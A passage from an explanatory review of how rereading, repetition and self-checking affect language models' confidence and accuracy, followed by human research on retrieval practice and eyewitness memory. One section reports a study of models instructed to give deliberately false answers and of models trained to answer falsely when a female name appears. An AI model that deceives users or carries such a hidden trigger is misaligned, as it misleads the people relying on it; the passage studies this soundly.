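The size of the problem depended on the method. SelfCheckGPT-Prompt, which has a model judge whether its answers support each other, got worse in 68 of 96 settings. EigenScore, which measures how much repeated answers vary, got worse in 48. In one example, a model gave a wrong answer to a question about Walter Matthau's first film. With a reasoning prompt, it cited "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Three of 15 separately drawn answers gave the correct film, *The Kentuckian*, so the variation between answers still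 showed some doubt.

A model can also repeat a mistake across separate answers without seeing its earlier ones. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) drew three more answers for each question that a model had got wrong. All three repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet's eight, though these numbers are small.

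Snowballing makes detection even harder. In Chakrabarti's experiments, the model's uncertainty about the next token rose sharply at the first false claim, then fell by half within one token. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers, was 28–34% lower for the false claims that followed than for the first one. A detector that relies on uncertainty is therefore most useful at the start of a run of errors.

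### A model's preference for its own answer

The most direct evidence that a model's own answer affects its confidence comes from Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. Their main experiment gave Gemma 3 12B 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. After the model chose, a second prompt asked for its final answer. The researchers varied two things:

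- **The first answer.** The conversation either showed it or replaced it with "xx".
- **Advice.** The prompt reported the answer of another model, which agreed, disagreed or was blanked out, and stated that model's accuracy. The other model didn't exist.

Replacing the first answer with "xx" removes all trace of it, which researchers can't do with people, who remember what they chose.

To measure confidence, they used the raw scores *x* that the model assigned to the two options:

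confidence in option *i* = exp(*xᵢ*/τ) / Σ exp(*xⱼ*/τ).

They chose τ = 3.3 because it made confidence match accuracy most closely. If one option scores 3.3 points higher than the other, the model's confidence in it is 73%, compared with 96% without the correction.

The model changed its first answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. With opposing advice, it changed 85.0% of hidden answers and 39.2% of visible ones. It never changed a visible answer when it received no advice. Overall, seeing its answer raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

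Without advice, the model was almost perfectly calibrated when its earlier answer was hidden, but overconfident by 21 points when that answer was visible. Seeing the answer was the only difference between the two conditions, and it gave the model no new information about the city.

Kumaran and colleagues then tested three explanations for the model's preference for its visible answer. The model didn't seem to be just copying. When they gave it an easy task, deciding which of two numbers is even, and replaced its answer with the wrong number, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was shown. The preference also didn't seem to come from text in the prompt outweighing facts in the weights, because it was just as strong when the questions were about invented cities whose latitudes were all in the prompt.

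In the last test, the researchers told the model that the first answer came from a different model of similar size. The model then changed the answer 31.3% of the time when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible, which was not a significant difference. The preference therefore depended on the model treating the answer as its own.

Seeing its own answer makes the model harder to dissuade, but it still overreacts to disagreement. When its answer was hidden, opposing advice changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Agreeing advice had about the right effect. The overreaction to disagreement persisted when the answer was visible, so a user who objects to a correct answer could lead the model to abandon it.

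Keeping the first answer is also often sensible. The researchers set the difficulty so that the model would be right about 75% of the time, so a model that never changed its answer would do fairly well. The problem is that the same mechanism raises the model's confidence whether its answer is right or wrong.

The experiment is still some distance from open recall. The model chose between two options, could not abstain and saw its answer only once, so the results don't show whether a second or third repetition would add anything. The same preference appeared on a four-option version of SimpleQA, and GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to visible answers more often. For a developer who wants an honest confidence rating, the results suggest asking for it where the model can't see its earlier answer. (The next section looks at checking answers in a fresh context.)

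### Repeated statements and ratings of truth

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-3 does the same. They wrote 100 statements, such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches", and had 1,000 people and 1,000 simulated participants rate them from 1 to 6. The participants first rated some statements on truth, interest, importance or sentiment, then rated a second batch that included some of the same ones.

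For a statement in the middle of the scale, earlier exposure raised the truth rating by 0.54 points in GPT-3 and 0.26 in people. It didn't significantly raise ratings of interest, importance or sentiment. The truth rating also didn't rise when GPT-3 or people had already rated the same statement for truth, but GPT-3 may have just repeated its earlier ratings, since the second prompt listed them.

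GPT-3 is now obsolete, and newer models behave less uniformly. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested four models on the same 100 statements. Each model played a social media user reading five news feeds of four posts each, and one statement appeared in every feed. The model then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The researchers collected 336,000 ratings. The table shows how much higher the models rated the repeated statements than the new ones.

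| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Gemma's ratings of repeated statements rose most for truth, which fits the illusory truth effect. Qwen's rose even more for importance than for truth, so familiarity seems to have made it rate everything higher. Llama rated repeated statements slightly truer but lower on everything else. GPT-5-nano showed no significant change in truth or importance and rated repeated statements less interesting.

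The number of ratings overstates the amount of evidence. Ratings were practically identical when the researchers reran the same feeds, and raising the temperature (the setting that makes output more random) had no significant effect. The other posts in the feeds accounted for 25% of the variation in ratings, while repetition, the choice of model and the type of rating together explained 6.4%. The study also compared statements that had appeared five times with statements that had not appeared, so it can't separate the effect of repetition from that of a single exposure.

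Even a large effect on these ratings would be only indirect evidence about recall. The statements came from other people, and Kumaran and colleagues found that whether a model takes an answer to be its own matters a great deal. The models in the social media experiment were also playing a character, and their ratings in character may not match their answers to a plain question. Rating a given statement is also easier than producing an answer from memory. A model could give "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches" a higher truth rating after five exposures and still give the correct number when asked how many arches it has.

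The capital cities experiment in *Memory vs. Context?* comes closer to testing recall, but the repeated false statement came from the prompt. In a direct test of self-rehearsal, a model would write its own wrong answer several times and then answer the question again. As a control, the same text would appear under another model's name. Researchers would record accuracy, confidence and abstentions in both cases.

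## Re-reading an answer in order to check it

When a model rereads its own answer and continues the text, it tends to write text that fits the answer, even if the answer is wrong. Asking it to judge whether the answer is true makes "false" a plausible reply, but the model can still see its own answer and tends to favor it. Rereading makes a model more honest only if it leads the model to abstain on wrong answers or lowers its confidence in them more than in right ones.

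The three main checking methods differ in how much of its first answer the model sees. The last section's question about John Mylopoulos, who became a fellow of AAAI in 1993, can illustrate them. Suppose a model's draft says 2005. The model could have guessed that date, or it could have learned it from an error in its training text, in which case it would give 2005 every time. The table shows invented responses for both cases.

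| Check | If 2005 is a guess | If the model has learned 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Reread the draft and say how likely it is to be true | 60% | 95% |
| Answer "When did Mylopoulos become an AAAI fellow?" with the draft hidden | 2009 | 2005 |
| Answer the original question in five new conversations | 2005, 2009, 1998, 2005, 2011 | 2005 all five times |

If 2005 is a guess, the model gives a different year when it checks without seeing its draft, and its five attempts vary, so it has a reason to abstain. But if the model has learned the wrong date, all three checks confirm it.

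### The probability that an answer is true

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested the first kind of check on models of up to 52 billion parameters:

1. The model answers a question.
2. A new prompt shows the question with that answer as the "proposed answer", and asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false.
3. The researchers read off the probabilities of the two letters and calculate P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)).

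When the prompt contained no worked examples, the scores were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. Twenty examples improved calibration considerably. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were then far more likely to be right than its answers in general. Kadavath and colleagues suspected that a model's own answers are harder for it to judge than answers from other sources, because it generates answers that already seem plausible to it.

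In a second version, the prompt also listed five answers the model had generated for the same question. For a question about the third US president, the list was James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Jefferson again and George Washington, and the model had to judge whether Monroe was correct. Adding the list improved its judgments of short factual answers but helped less with code and written math solutions. The model can see from the list how much its answers vary, so this version combines rereading with comparing separate attempts.

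Newer models don't reliably benefit from seeing the other answers. In *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026) tested five models on three sets of questions. When shown a single answer, GPT-OSS-120B separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, while the other four models had AUROCs of 57% to 73%. In a related test with four sampled answers, showing the model the alternatives raised the AUROC in seven of the 15 comparisons and lowered it in eight. The prompt contained no worked examples, which may have hurt the scores. It also asked whether the answer was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", so a "no" didn't necessarily mean the answer was false.

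Adding a "none of the above" option was more useful. Kapikiran and colleagues listed it alongside the four answers and treated a high probability on it as a warning. This improved the AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons for the largest and smallest models. It is also the closest of these checks to abstention, because the model can reject all of its own answers.

The most accurate of the five models was never the best judge of its own answers. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) found a similar mismatch in two 7-billion-parameter models. One answered 44.2% of the questions correctly on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and judged its own answers correctly 62.1% of the time. The other answered 45.2% correctly but judged its own answers correctly only 56.7% of the time.

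On simple factual questions, a model may be able to judge whether it knows the fact almost as well from the question alone as after seeing its answer. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared models' confidence before and after they answered. On TriviaQA, calibration hardly improved after answering, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's became slightly worse.

Models' hidden states seem to contain more information about whether an answer is correct than their stated confidence reflects. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), Qwen3-14B's stated confidence on TriviaQA had a calibration error of 17.8 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for a probe of its hidden states. The probe had the advantage of training on 10,000 other TriviaQA questions, but it could only draw on information in the hidden states.

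### Check questions with the draft hidden

Chain-of-Verification replaces a judgment of the answer with new questions about its facts. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer. Asked for politicians born in New York, it might list Hillary Clinton.
2. It writes check questions, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
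3. It answers them. (She was born in Chicago.)
4. It rewrites the draft to fit the new answers, and so removes Clinton.

The researchers varied what the model could see in the third step. The table gives the results for Llama 65B on 56 questions whose answers were people with a given profession born in a given city.

| Version | In view during the check | Right names per question | Wrong names per question | Share right |
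|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% |
| Joint | The draft and all the check questions | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% |
| Two-step | All the check questions | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% |
| Factored | One check question at a time | 0.38 | 0.79 | 32% |

Hiding the draft removed more wrong names and almost no additional right ones. But the joint version, where the model could see the draft, had already removed two-thirds of the wrong names, so most of the benefit came from asking specific questions. All three versions also lost about a third of the right names.

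The model answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly, although only 17% of the names in its lists were right. The direction of the questions may explain much of this gap. The original question gives a city and asks for people, while the check question gives a person and asks for the city, which is the order biographies usually use. A check question can therefore avoid the reversal curse. For Mylopoulos's date, the check question only repeats the original question, so the method is less useful.

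Open questions, which ask for a fact, worked better than yes-or-no questions. On a harder list task, 22% of the names were right after open questions and 19% after yes-or-no ones. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim in a yes-or-no question whether it was true or false. A yes-or-no question also shows the model the draft's claim again, which undoes some of the benefit of hiding it.

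The method also worked on longer text. With the draft hidden and an extra step to compare it with the new answers, the share of supported facts in biographies rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Unsupported facts per biography therefore fell from about 7.3 to 3.5, and supported facts from about 9.3 to 8.8.

Llama 65B is a 2023 model that did not reason before answering, so these gains may not carry over to current models. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 programs, tutorials and scripts, planted five errors in each, and then had the model review them. Its F-score was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the session where it had written them, which is not a significant difference. It found 48% of the factual errors in the new session and 50% in the original one. A second review in the original session, with the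 first one in view, had an F-score of 21.7%.

These results are weak evidence. Song excluded one of the three same-session runs because its records might not have been genuine model output, and including it would have made the new session look significantly better. The model also had not made the planted errors itself, so it had no wrong belief to overcome.

### Agreement between fresh attempts

The third check compares answers from separate conversations, so no attempt can copy another. One common way to score agreement is semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning and calculates

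*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*. In the Mylopoulos example, the guessing model gives 2005 twice and three other years once each, so *H* is 1.33. The maximum for five answers is 1.61. A model that gives 2005 every time has an *H* of 0, and so does one that gives 1993 every time. The formula uses only the sizes of the groups, so it cannot distinguish a stable error from a stable fact.

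The chance that all attempts agree depends on how strongly the model favors one answer. If it gives 2005 40% of the time, it will give 2005 in all five attempts only 1% of the time (0.4⁵). At 95%, it will do so 77% of the time. More attempts would eventually reveal some variation at 95%, but not if the model always gives the same date.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured this weakness in four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They drew 15 extra answers to each question and counted an error as repeated if all 15 matched the original. The ranges in the table cover the four models on two question sets.

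| Method | AUROC on errors that varied | AUROC on repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 82–92% | 36–54% |
| P(True) | 67–85% | 53–75% |

Scores below 50% mean the repeated errors looked more certain than the right answers. This happens because repeated errors, by definition, never vary, while some right answers do. P(True) was worse at detecting errors that varied but usually better at detecting repeated ones, so rereading an answer can sometimes reveal doubt that variation doesn't show.

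Repeated errors may matter more as models improve. On a set of science questions, Tan and colleagues found that larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied than smaller models did, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. Agreement is still useful in strong models. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored higher when it abstained on inconsistent answers. But checking for agreement can't catch errors that the model repeats consistently.

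### Correcting an answer without outside help

Self-correction requires a model to check its answer and, if it is wrong, replace it with a right one. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer, criticize their answer, and then answer again. On 100 closed-book HotpotQA questions, GPT-4 got 49 right at first, 49 after one round and 43 after two. GPT-3.5 got 26 right at first and 25 after each round. The samples are small, but accuracy also fell on larger sets of math and commonsense questions.

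Taking the most common of several independent answers improved accuracy more than having copies of the model criticize one another. On math problems, GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with a single answer, 83.0% when three copies criticized one another's answers, and 88.2% when the researchers took the most common of nine separate answers. The last two methods each used nine responses in total.

Later results are less uniformly negative. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models and found that revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, but in only 10 of 28 on math problems and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. The change in accuracy is

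Δ = (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *h*,

where *a* is the initial accuracy, *r* is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *h* is the share of right answers that it spoils. On the reading questions, Llama 3.1 70B started at 89% and repaired 35% of its errors while spoiling only 5.4% of its right answers. Its accuracy still fell by 1.1 points, because it had so many more right answers to spoil. With the same two rates, a model that started at 50% would gain about 15 points.

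*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found that self-correction helped most consistently when an answer was easy to verify. A model can redo a sum or check whether a sentence contains a required word, but it can't check a date like "2005" that way because nothing in the date itself shows that it is wrong.

Sometimes a model could correct an error but doesn't. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. If a user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, the model corrected it, but if its own reply contained the same claim, it often just stopped. Tsui defines the blind spot as

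1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error).

The blind spot averaged 64.5% in 14 models without reasoning training, but was small or even negative in reasoning models.

Part of this difference may arise because the model writes a new reply when the error is in the user's message, but has to continue a partly written text when the error is in its own reply. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of whose error it is from the effect of where it appears. Adding the word "Wait" after the model's own error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, apparently because it prompted the model to check its text rather than just continue it. The same word did little to improve accuracy on the factual questions in the last section, perhaps because prompting a check doesn't supply a missing fact.

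Tsui's results for real factual errors support this. When two small models saw their own false answers as text from a user, they corrected only 5.3% and 10.8% of them. The models must have had the right fact for the answers they corrected, but for the rest they may have lacked it or failed to use it.

### Scoring a fixed answer in a new conversation

A model can also judge an answer outside the conversation that produced it. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study answers meant to mislead. A model first answered a question, then rated how likely its answer was to be true and how firmly it could defend it. The researchers then gave the same model only the question and answer, without the earlier instructions or ratings, and asked again how likely the answer was to be true.

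Models told to give false answers rated their confidence in those answers at 0.05 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a new conversation without that instruction, the ratings stayed at about 0.05 on one test and typically rose to between 0.07 and 0.27 on the other two. The instruction therefore accounted for some of the low confidence, but the models still rated the answers as probably false.

In other cases, nobody asked for a false answer, but a second model read the reasoning and flagged some answers as deceptive. In a new conversation, two models rated the flagged answers 0.16 to 0.56 and the unflagged ones 0.77 to 0.81. A model can evidently rate an answer honestly even when the answer itself was dishonest.

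The wording of the question also affects the confidence a model reports. When Asad and colleagues told Qwen3-32B to report the highest confidence it could justify, its rating of how firmly it could defend its false answers rose from 0.44 to 0.85 on one test, while its rating of how likely they were to be true stayed below 0.1. A developer who wants honest confidence ratings should therefore ask how likely an answer is to be true rather than how firmly the model could defend it.

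These findings apply to confabulation only indirectly, because the study excluded ordinary errors from the flagged group. The answer also remained visible, so a plausible false date could still influence the rating.

Another experiment in the study tested a case closer to an error that a model makes every time. Other researchers had trained models to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the user's message contained a female name. Two of these models rated their false answers 0.84 and 0.87 as they gave them. Asad and colleagues conclude that these models behave as if they believe what training taught them. Checking the answer in a new conversation would probably not help, because the error is in the weights.

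### What only another source can add

Separate attempts and new conversations remove the influence of the first answer, but every attempt still uses the same weights. A second model has different weights and often makes different errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. Adding a second model's hidden states to a probe raised its AUROC on repeated errors by 1 to 8 points when training and test questions came from the same set.

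A second model can also reject fewer right answers than the model that wrote them. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 hard math problems, of which it got 52 right. Reviewing its own solutions, it rejected 18 of those 52, while gpt-oss-20b, a model from another company, rejected one. After revision, 58% of the answers were correct with self-review, which was not a significant gain, and 64% were correct with review by gpt-oss-20b. The second model may simply be better at math, and 16% of its reviews were unreadable and counted as approvals, which understates how often it rejected right answers. Two models can also learn the same popular misconception, so their agreement doesn't prove an answer is true.

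Even feedback that contains no facts about the question can help. In another test, Huang and colleagues used the correct answers to stop the self-correction as soon as the model was right, and GPT-4's score on the HotpotQA questions rose from 49% to 59%. The model received only a signal to stop or try again, so it must have been able to produce the extra right answers, by recall or by guessing, but not to recognize them reliably. Someone who gets 2005 from a model five times can be fairly sure that it isn't a random guess, but would need a source such as AAAI's list of fellows to find out that it is wrong.

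## Re-reading and retrieval practice in people

Rereading a text does little to help people remember it after a few days, although it can make them more confident. Trying to recall the text without looking at it helps much more, a benefit psychologists call the testing effect. Retrieval practice is the deliberate use of such recall to learn. But recall can strengthen mistakes, and witnesses who answer the same questions repeatedly can become more confident in their answers without becoming more accurate.

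### Rereading a passage or recalling it

Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, had 120 students learn two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters. The students read one passage for two seven-minute periods. They read the other for one seven-minute period, then spent a second writing down as much of it as they could remember, without feedback. Each student took a final recall test after five minutes, two days or one week. The table shows how many of a passage's 30 ideas they recalled.

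| Delay before the final test | Read in both periods | Read, then recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | 81% | 75% |
| Two days | 54% | 68% |
| One week | 42% | 56% |

Students did better on a test five minutes later if they had reread the passage, but better after two days and after a week if they had practiced recalling it. Extra exposure to the text can't explain the later advantage of recall practice, because students saw the whole passage again when they reread it but produced only about 70% of it on the practice test.

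In a second experiment with more repetition, another 180 students learned one passage over four periods, then rated how well they would remember it in a week, from 1 (not very well) to 7 (very well).

| | Four reading periods | Three reading, one recall | One reading, three recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times they read the passage | 14.2 | 10.3 | 3.4 |
| Predicted memory (1–7) | 4.8 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Recalled after five minutes | 83% | 78% | 71% |
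| Recalled after one week | 40% | 56% | 61% |

The students who read the passage 14 times expected to remember it best but remembered it worst. The ratings show that the groups' predictions were in the wrong order, but not how overconfident these students were, because a rating of 4.8 out of 7 doesn't correspond to a percentage recalled. The predictions would have been in the right order for a test five minutes later. Students may have judged their future memory by how easily the text came to mind at the time.

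One recall test brought most of the benefit. The further gain from three tests, from 56% to 61%, is small enough to be chance.

### Word pairs

Karpicke and Roediger (2008), in *The Critical Importance of Retrieval for Learning*, studied what happens when people keep practicing something they can already recall. Students learned 40 Swahili words with their English translations, such as *mashua* (boat), in four study periods alternating with four tests. Once a student had recalled a pair correctly, what they did with it next depended on their group.

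| After the first correct recall | Total study and test trials | Predicted recall after a week | Actual recall after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study and test the pair again | 320 | 52% | About 80% |
| Only test it again | 237 | 51% | About 80% |
| Only study it again | 243 | 55% | 36% |
| Drop it | 155 | 51% | 33% |

All four groups learned the list equally fast, and nearly every student had recalled all 40 pairs by the end. A week later, the lowest score among students who had kept testing themselves (63%) was higher than the highest score among the others (60%). About 80 additional test trials more than doubled recall, while a similar number of additional study trials made almost no difference.

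Students in all groups predicted that they would remember about half the words. Those who had kept testing themselves underestimated their recall by nearly 30 percentage points, and the others overestimated theirs by nearly 20.

Karpicke and Roediger's experiment divided only 40 students among the four conditions. It may also have understated the benefit of restudying, because dropping words from the tests brought the study trials closer together, and people learn less from closely spaced repetitions. In *The Critical Importance of Retrieval—and Spacing—for Learning* (2016), Soderstrom, Kerr and Bjork replicated the original result. They then removed the differences in spacing by having each student learn different words under each condition, and found that restudying helped too.

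Studying still helps people who practice retrieval. *Repeated retrieval during learning is the key to long-term retention* (Karpicke and Roediger, 2007) found that students who took repeated tests on word lists remembered more after a week than students who studied repeatedly, but those who alternated between study and tests remembered the most.

### What rereading does

Students often reread a text straight after finishing it. In four experiments with textbook chapters and a magazine article, Callender and McDaniel (2009, *The limited benefits of rereading educational texts*) found that an immediate second reading rarely improved scores on multiple-choice questions, short-answer questions or summaries. Reviewers who compared common study techniques rated rereading low in utility and recommended practice tests instead.

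Rereading did help in a similar 2012 study by Katherine Rawson, which MacLeod, Bianchi and MacLeod describe in *Online Studying and Restudying Text Versus Video*. Rawson suggested that the students in the earlier experiments had skimmed the text the second time. Other researchers interrupted readers to ask what they were thinking about, and found that their minds wandered more during the second reading. If either explanation is right, the benefit depends on how attentively people reread. Leaving some time between readings may also help.

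Rereading can also help people judge which texts they understood best. In *The rereading effect*, Rawson, Dunlosky and Thiede (2000) had people read several texts once or twice, rate how well they understood each one, and take a test. The ratings matched the scores more closely among those who had read the texts twice. This doesn't contradict the overconfidence that Roediger and Karpicke found, because a reader can overestimate their memory of every text and still know which one they understood best.

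### How large the testing effect is

Rowland (2014), in *The Effect of Testing Versus Restudy on Retention*, combined 159 laboratory comparisons in which people spent equal time on a practice test or on restudying. To put different tests on one scale, Rowland used

*g* = *J* × (mean score after testing − mean score after restudying) / standard deviation,

where the standard deviation measures how widely scores vary and *J* is a small correction for sample size. The average *g* was 0.50. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who took a practice test would then do better than about 69% of those who restudied. Restudying did better in 18% of the comparisons.

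The effect was larger when the final test came at least a day later (0.69) than when it came sooner (0.41). It was still positive at the shorter delays, so rereading does not generally have the advantage that Roediger and Karpicke found after five minutes.

Feedback (seeing the material again after a test) raised the average *g* from 0.39 to 0.73. It also reversed the effect of difficulty, as the table of *g* values shows.

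| Recalled on the practice test | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| 51–75% | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| More than 75% | 0.56 | 0.40 |

Without feedback, people practice only what they recall, so a test that is too hard helps no more than restudying. With feedback, they can also learn the items they missed, and a hard test helps most. Rowland advises caution about the last column because it draws on a limited set of studies. The rows also come from different experiments, which may have differed in other ways.

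The measured benefit of quizzing in classrooms depends on what the comparison group did. *Testing (Quizzing) Boosts Classroom Learning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2021) combined 222 studies with 48,478 students and found an average effect size of 0.499. An average like this can mix comparisons with restudying and with doing nothing. The paper cites a 2017 meta-analysis by Adesope and colleagues, which found an effect size of 0.93 when the comparison group did nothing or an unrelated task, but 0.51 when it restudied. According to the Learning Scientists' *New Meta-analysis of 217 Retrieval Practice Studies*, the 2017 meta-analysis also found benefits on transfer tests, which require people to apply what they learned in a new way.

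The most recent review, *Testing frequency and student achievement* (Dietrichson, Seerup and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious. It included only primary and secondary schools and excluded studies whose final test unfairly favored one group, for example by repeating practice material the other group had never seen. Compared with no practice tests, practice tests had an average effect of 0.22 in studies that compared different groups of students and 0.46 in studies that compared the same students under both conditions. They seemed to help less when the material was complex or when the alternative was another active way of learning.

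Retrieval practice sometimes does not improve learning. Sigayret, Parmentier and Silvestre (2026), in *Testing the testing effect on prolific*, report no benefit among people they recruited online. In *The Testing Effect for Visual Materials Depends on Preexisting Knowledge*, restudying pictures of squiggles helped people learn them more than retrieval did. This may be because retrieval requires some existing knowledge, and people have little that relates to meaningless shapes.

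### Why recall strengthens memory

Tests help people learn indirectly by showing them what they still need to study and by making them work harder beforehand. Karpicke (2025), in *Retrieval-based learning*, separates these benefits from the direct effect of recall, which remains when people get no feedback and no chance to restudy. Karpicke describes an experiment from 1937 in which people studied line drawings and reproduced them from memory. People who drew them only once forgot more the longer they waited, up to two months, while those who drew them again at every interval forgot little or nothing. The experiment had no restudy group, so it can't rule out that seeing the drawings again would have worked as well.

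There are several explanations for the direct effect, and more than one may be right:

- **Effort.** Recalling something with difficulty strengthens it more than recalling it easily. In Rowland's analysis, practice tests that required people to produce an answer had larger effects (0.72 to 0.81) than tests that only required them to recognize it (0.36), when people did well on the practice test or got feedback. But Adesope and colleagues found the opposite, with 0.70 for multiple-choice tests and 0.62 for free recall.
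- **Elaboration.** Someone trying to recall which word went with "animal" may think of "dog" and "lion" before reaching "cat", and those words can later serve as additional cues.
- **Similarity.** A practice test exercises the skill that the final test requires. Yang and colleagues found support for this in classrooms, but in Rowland's laboratory studies the effect was no larger when the two tests had the same format.
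- **Context.** To recall a word from a list, people think back to the occasion on which they learned it. Karpicke argues that this updates the memory with details of the new occasion, which provides more ways to reach it later.

Karpicke and Smith (2012) tested whether elaboration explains the benefit of retrieval by using pairs such as "castle–castle", where the cue is the answer and leaves little to elaborate. Repeated retrieval still helped, so elaboration can't be the whole explanation. Gupta, Pan and Rickard (2026), in *Semantic relatedness and the efficacy of retrieval practice*, found that the benefit of testing was 26% smaller for closely related words than for loosely related ones. This could be because an easy search takes less effort or because it brings fewer other words to mind.

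None of these accounts easily explains why rereading can lead to better recall than testing at first but worse recall later. Kornell, Bjork and Garcia proposed in 2011 that restudying strengthens every item a little, while a test without feedback strengthens the recalled items a lot and leaves the others as they were. Rowland considers this explanation a good fit for the evidence.

In an invented example, a student can recall an idea only if its strength is at least 10. Restudying brings all 30 ideas in a passage to 12. A practice test brings the 21 ideas the student recalls to 20 and leaves the other nine at 8. The student can therefore recall 30 ideas right after restudying, but only 21 right after the test. If every idea then loses 5 points over a week, the restudied ideas fall to 7 and the student can recall none of them, while the 21 ideas recalled on the test fall to 15 and the student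 can still recall them all. Real memories vary in strength, so the advantage shifts from restudying to testing more gradually.

### Errors people make while practicing

A wrong answer on a practice test can also persist. Hausman and Rhodes (2018), in *When Pretesting Fails to Enhance Learning*, tested people before they had learned the material, so many of the answers were wrong. On the final test, people repeated their mistakes about concepts significantly more often than mistakes about facts. Giving them the correct answers, or just marking each answer right or wrong, improved their scores when the same conceptual questions came up again. Hausman and Rhodes suspect that people memorized those answers without understanding the concepts better.

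Multiple-choice tests carry a similar risk, because they show people plausible false answers. Roediger and Marsh, in *The Positive and Negative Consequences of Multiple-Choice Testing* (2005), found that taking such a test without feedback helped students answer the same questions on a later test that gave no options. It also made them more likely to answer with one of the false options, even though the researchers had told them not to guess.

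Butterfield and Metcalfe (2001), in *Errors Committed with High Confidence Are Hypercorrected*, found that once people saw the right answer, they were more likely to correct errors they had been sure of than errors they had doubted. Surprise may make them pay more attention to the correction. Someone has to provide that correction, since a person who is sure of a wrong answer has little reason to check it.

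### When repeated questions distort memory

Witnesses may describe an event to the police, lawyers and a court, but they rarely get feedback because nobody there knows for certain what happened. Shaw and McClure, in *Repeated Postevent Questioning Can Lead to Elevated Levels of Eyewitness Confidence* (1996), staged an interruption in a classroom and questioned students about it several times over the following weeks. The students became more confident in the answers they had given repeatedly, but those answers were no more accurate. Repeating an answer makes it come to mind more easily, and witnesses may mistake that ease for a clear memory of the event.

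This can mislead a jury, because jurors tend to trust confident witnesses. A witness's confidence in a first interview can be some evidence of accuracy, but by the fifth interview it is partly a result of having been interviewed four times already.

Pressure to answer can do more damage. In *Interviewing Witnesses* (2001), Zaragoza, Payment and colleagues showed people a film clip and then asked about things that had not happened in it, such as where a character had been bleeding after a fall, although he had not bled. Many people objected that they hadn't seen this, but the interviewer insisted on an answer, so they had to make one up. Psychologists call this forced confabulation.

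The interviewer responded neutrally to some of the invented answers and told people that others were correct. A week later, people remembered some of the invented details as part of the film, more often and with more confidence when the interviewer had confirmed them. They were also more likely to mention the confirmed details when they described the film in their own words one to two months later.

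So people who had known they were guessing could later forget that they had guessed. Psychologists call this a failure of source monitoring, the process of judging where a memory came from. A person may remember the bleeding knee vividly but forget that it came from their own answer. Accurate feedback corrects errors, but the feedback here made them worse because it was false.

Repeated attempts can also lead to errors when nobody applies pressure. People who try to recall a set of pictures several times often remember some that they missed at first, without seeing the pictures again. If the total rises from one attempt to the next, psychologists call this hypermnesia. The total does not always rise. For example, Roediger and Karpicke's students recalled 20.9, 21.2 and 21.1 ideas on three tests in a row.

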